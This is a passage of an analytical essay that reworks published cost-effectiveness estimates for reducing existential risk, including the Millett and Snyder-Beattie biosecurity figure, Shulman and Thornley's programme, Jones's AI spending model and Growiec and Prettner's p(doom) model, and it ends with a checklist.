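The third mistake is to ignore population dynamics by counting how many people a region could support instead of how many are likely to live there. Thorstad applies this criticism to Tarsney's model of space settlement. If settlers need a thousand years to fill each planet before travelling five light-years to the next, they expand 20 times more slowly than Tarsney assumes. Research on existential risk then does more good than health programmes only if the risk is below 0.145 percent per century, compared with 1.34 percent under Tarsney's assumption.

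In comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord objects to the word "mistakes". He thinks that what Thorstad calls mistakes are debatable assumptions about risk and population, and that Thorstad replaces them with more misleading ones. Ord seems right about population, but the biosecurity estimate is also inconsistent.

### One estimate, step by step

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by a relative 1 percent. They assume that, without extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. Their highest estimate of the risk is 2 percent per century, so the spending would lower it by 0.02 percentage points and save 2 trillion life-years in expectation, at $0.125 each.

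Thorstad adds background risk by setting total risk at 20 percent in every century, and then limits the reduction to the present century. He doesn't apply the third correction to this estimate, but we can add it by assuming that the population halves every century, roughly as in the low-fertility forecast.

| Assumption changed | Life-years saved | Cost per life-year | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
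| Original estimate | 2 trillion | $0.125 | |
| Total risk is 20% per century, and the cut is permanent | 5 billion | $50 | 400 times |
| The cut lasts only this century | 1 billion | $250 | 5 times |
| Population halves every century | 330 million | $750 | 3 times |

For comparison, Thorstad puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per life-year. The original estimate is 800 times better than that, and the estimate with his two corrections is 2.5 times worse.

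The factors of 400 and 5 depend on how we read the original estimate. Its formula multiplies one century's reduction in risk by the whole million years, so it already fits a reduction that lasts only one century. On that reading, the two factors form a single correction by a factor of 2,000, because the world that the spending saves should last five centuries instead of 10,000. The population correction would raise the cost by a factor of 5,000 if applied to the original estimate alone, but it is small here because a future of five centuries has few later generations to lose.

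The original estimate is also internally inconsistent. A constant biological risk of 2 percent per century would end humanity after about 50 centuries on average, even without any other danger. Thorstad notes in a footnote that risk and the length of the future are strongly linked, so modellers shouldn't estimate them separately. Suppose the biological risk is equally likely to be 4 percent in every century or zero. The average risk is then 2 percent and the average future is about 5,000 centuries, and multiplying these averages makes a 1 percent cut in the risk worth one century. But the cut only helps if the risk is 4 percent, in which case the future averages just 25 centuries, so its correct value is 0.005 centuries, 200 times less.

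### What a chance of safety restores

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes much the same reply as Chappell. The blogger supposes a 10 percent chance that risk can fall almost to zero and a 10 percent chance that humanity, once saved, survives long enough to reach that safety. Together these make the value of reducing risk about a hundred times lower than if safety were certain, but it is still enormous if the future is large enough.

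In the biosecurity estimate, this 1 percent chance raises the expected length of the saved future from 5 centuries to about 105. The cost falls from $250 to $12 per life-year, so the spending again does more good than the health programmes. This would hold even if the chance of a safe million years were only about 1 in 1,300.

This argument also depends on the estimate of biological risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's two other methods put that risk at no more than 0.014 percent per century. At that level, the chance of a safe million years would have to be about 18 percent for the spending to be as cost-effective as the health programmes.

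The estimate also depends on there being people to enjoy the safety. If the population halves every century, a million safe years contain few more life-years than two safe centuries. If lasting safety and a stable population each have an independent 1 percent chance, the cost is about $460 per life-year, not $12. Bentham's Bulldog responds that the future could contain 10^52 people or more, so a factor of a hundred hardly matters, and adds that any chance of infinite value would settle the question. But we can't rank actions by infinite expected value, because every alternative that leaves some chance of the same infinite outcome has infinite expected value too.

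Ord makes a similar reply to Thorstad with more modest numbers. The nautilus family of shellfish has survived for about 500 million years. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long would be worth more than the million years in the biosecurity estimate. He also says that Bostrom's estimate needs only a small chance, such as one in a million, that risk falls to the level of the safest species. That chance is too small, because it would reduce Bostrom's 100 million lives to 100. The estimate needs either a much higher probability, which Ord himself would give, or far more people than Bostrom assumed.

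The factor of 2,000 therefore doesn't hold, because it requires near certainty that risk will stay at 20 percent. Estimates should still state which century's risk an action lowers and what risk follows. Ord accepts this as a useful check, and he thinks Thorstad is right to stress that later generations must keep risk low. One century with a 10 percent risk adds as much total risk as 100,000 centuries at one in a million. Ord suggests a fixed budget of risk, of which each generation may use only a shrinking share. If the total hazard allowed were 0.2 and each century used half of what remained, humanity would have an 82 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

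Ord thinks the worry about fanaticism would be a better criticism, because the published figures may be about right as averages but get most of their value from unlikely, very long futures.

### Protecting people who are alive now

Ord writes that if risk stays high, the benefit of lowering it approaches the value of protecting the present generation. Several economists and philosophers have estimated that value directly.

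Shulman and Thornley ask what the United States should pay to prevent catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates to put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85 percent over the next decade, which gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in one. That is ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, and expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

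Shulman and Thornley assume that the programme reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With inputs they consider more reasonable (0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

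The weakest input is the effect of the programme. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of a 0.1 percentage-point reduction in risk by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in one out of a thousand. On the cautious inputs, the programme breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points. If the risk were a tenth as high and the programme removed the same share of it, the benefit would be $65 billion on the cautious inputs, which is less than the cost, and twice the cost on the other inputs.

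Passing a government's test is also easier than beating the best charities on cost-effectiveness. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. A reduction of 0.5 percentage points would lower that maximum to $16,000. A donor who cares only about people alive today could instead save a life for about $5,000 by funding malaria nets.

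Refuges for rebuilding civilization would also fail the government's test, because they would save few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as much as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. At $5 per American per year, that comes to $1.65 billion a year.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks a similar question about AI alone. His starting case assumes a single 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years. That figure falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent and rises to 23.2 percent if the risk is 2 percent. Across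 ten million simulations with varied inputs, the average is 8.1 percent, though in a third of them the best choice is to spend nothing.

These recommendations look far too high for their inputs. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. Jones calculates that people would give up at most about 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, yet 15.8 percent a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent. The March 2025 draft seems to count the lost consumption for one year instead of ten.

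With the units corrected, the risk has to be ten times as high to justify the same spending. Optimal spending in the model is then 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent, 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent, and zero if the risk is below about 2.4 percent. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 percent would still justify a huge programme.

Jones is also much more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much spending can reduce risk. In his baseline case, removing the first 0.1 percentage points of risk would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or $9 trillion for the United States. Shulman and Thornley expect the same reduction, across a wider set of dangers, to cost less than $400 billion. Neither figure comes from data on how spending has changed the risk.

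*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. It discounts the future by 3 percent a year. If *γ*, the curvature of utility, is 2, people should refuse any chance of immediate extinction above about 1 in 100,000. If *γ* is 1, so that utility has no upper limit as wealth grows, they should accept a chance of up to 45 percent. Even then, they would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption in every future year to remove a 10 percent risk.

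The limit of 1 in 100,000 comes largely from an unstated assumption. The published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death, which would make life just bearable on roughly a dollar a year. With *γ* at 2, a year of life is then worth 47,000 times a year's consumption. If a year of life is instead worth four times a year's consumption, which is closer to the figure of $10 million per life, the acceptable risk rises to about 11 percent.

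Willingness to pay is less sensitive to this input. With the same change and *γ* at 1, it falls only from 87.5 to 75 percent. But people would pay this out of incomes that grow by 30 percent a year. Someone who gave up 87.5 percent would be back at today's level of consumption within seven years, so the figure doesn't measure what people would pay without the boom.

### Why pessimism raises these values

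All three calculations value years that people can expect to enjoy fairly soon. A constant background risk of 20 percent per century shortens a remaining life of 40 years by less than two years. Adding this risk to Growiec and Prettner's model lowers the share of consumption that people would give up only slightly, from 87.5 to 86.6 percent.

The value at stake therefore hardly depends on later risk, so cutting the present risk by a given fraction is worth ten times as much when that risk is ten times as high. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth about the same at any level. A pessimist who expects the danger to continue forever thus has a strong reason to support work to reduce the risk, but that reason is the lives of people who already exist.

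### A short checklist

- **Time unit:** Is the risk per year, per decade or per century, and do the costs cover the same period as the benefits?
- **Kind of reduction:** Is the cut a fraction of the risk or a number of percentage points, and does it apply to this century or to the whole future?
- **Later risk path:** Which dangers remain afterwards, and how likely is it that they fall, how far and how soon?
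- **Value path:** How many people live in each later period, how well do they live, and how much of the total comes from one unlikely future?
- **Cost:** What evidence links the spending to the reduction, and is the alternative a government programme or the best available charity?
- **Persistence:** How long does the reduction last, and would somebody else have achieved it soon anyway?
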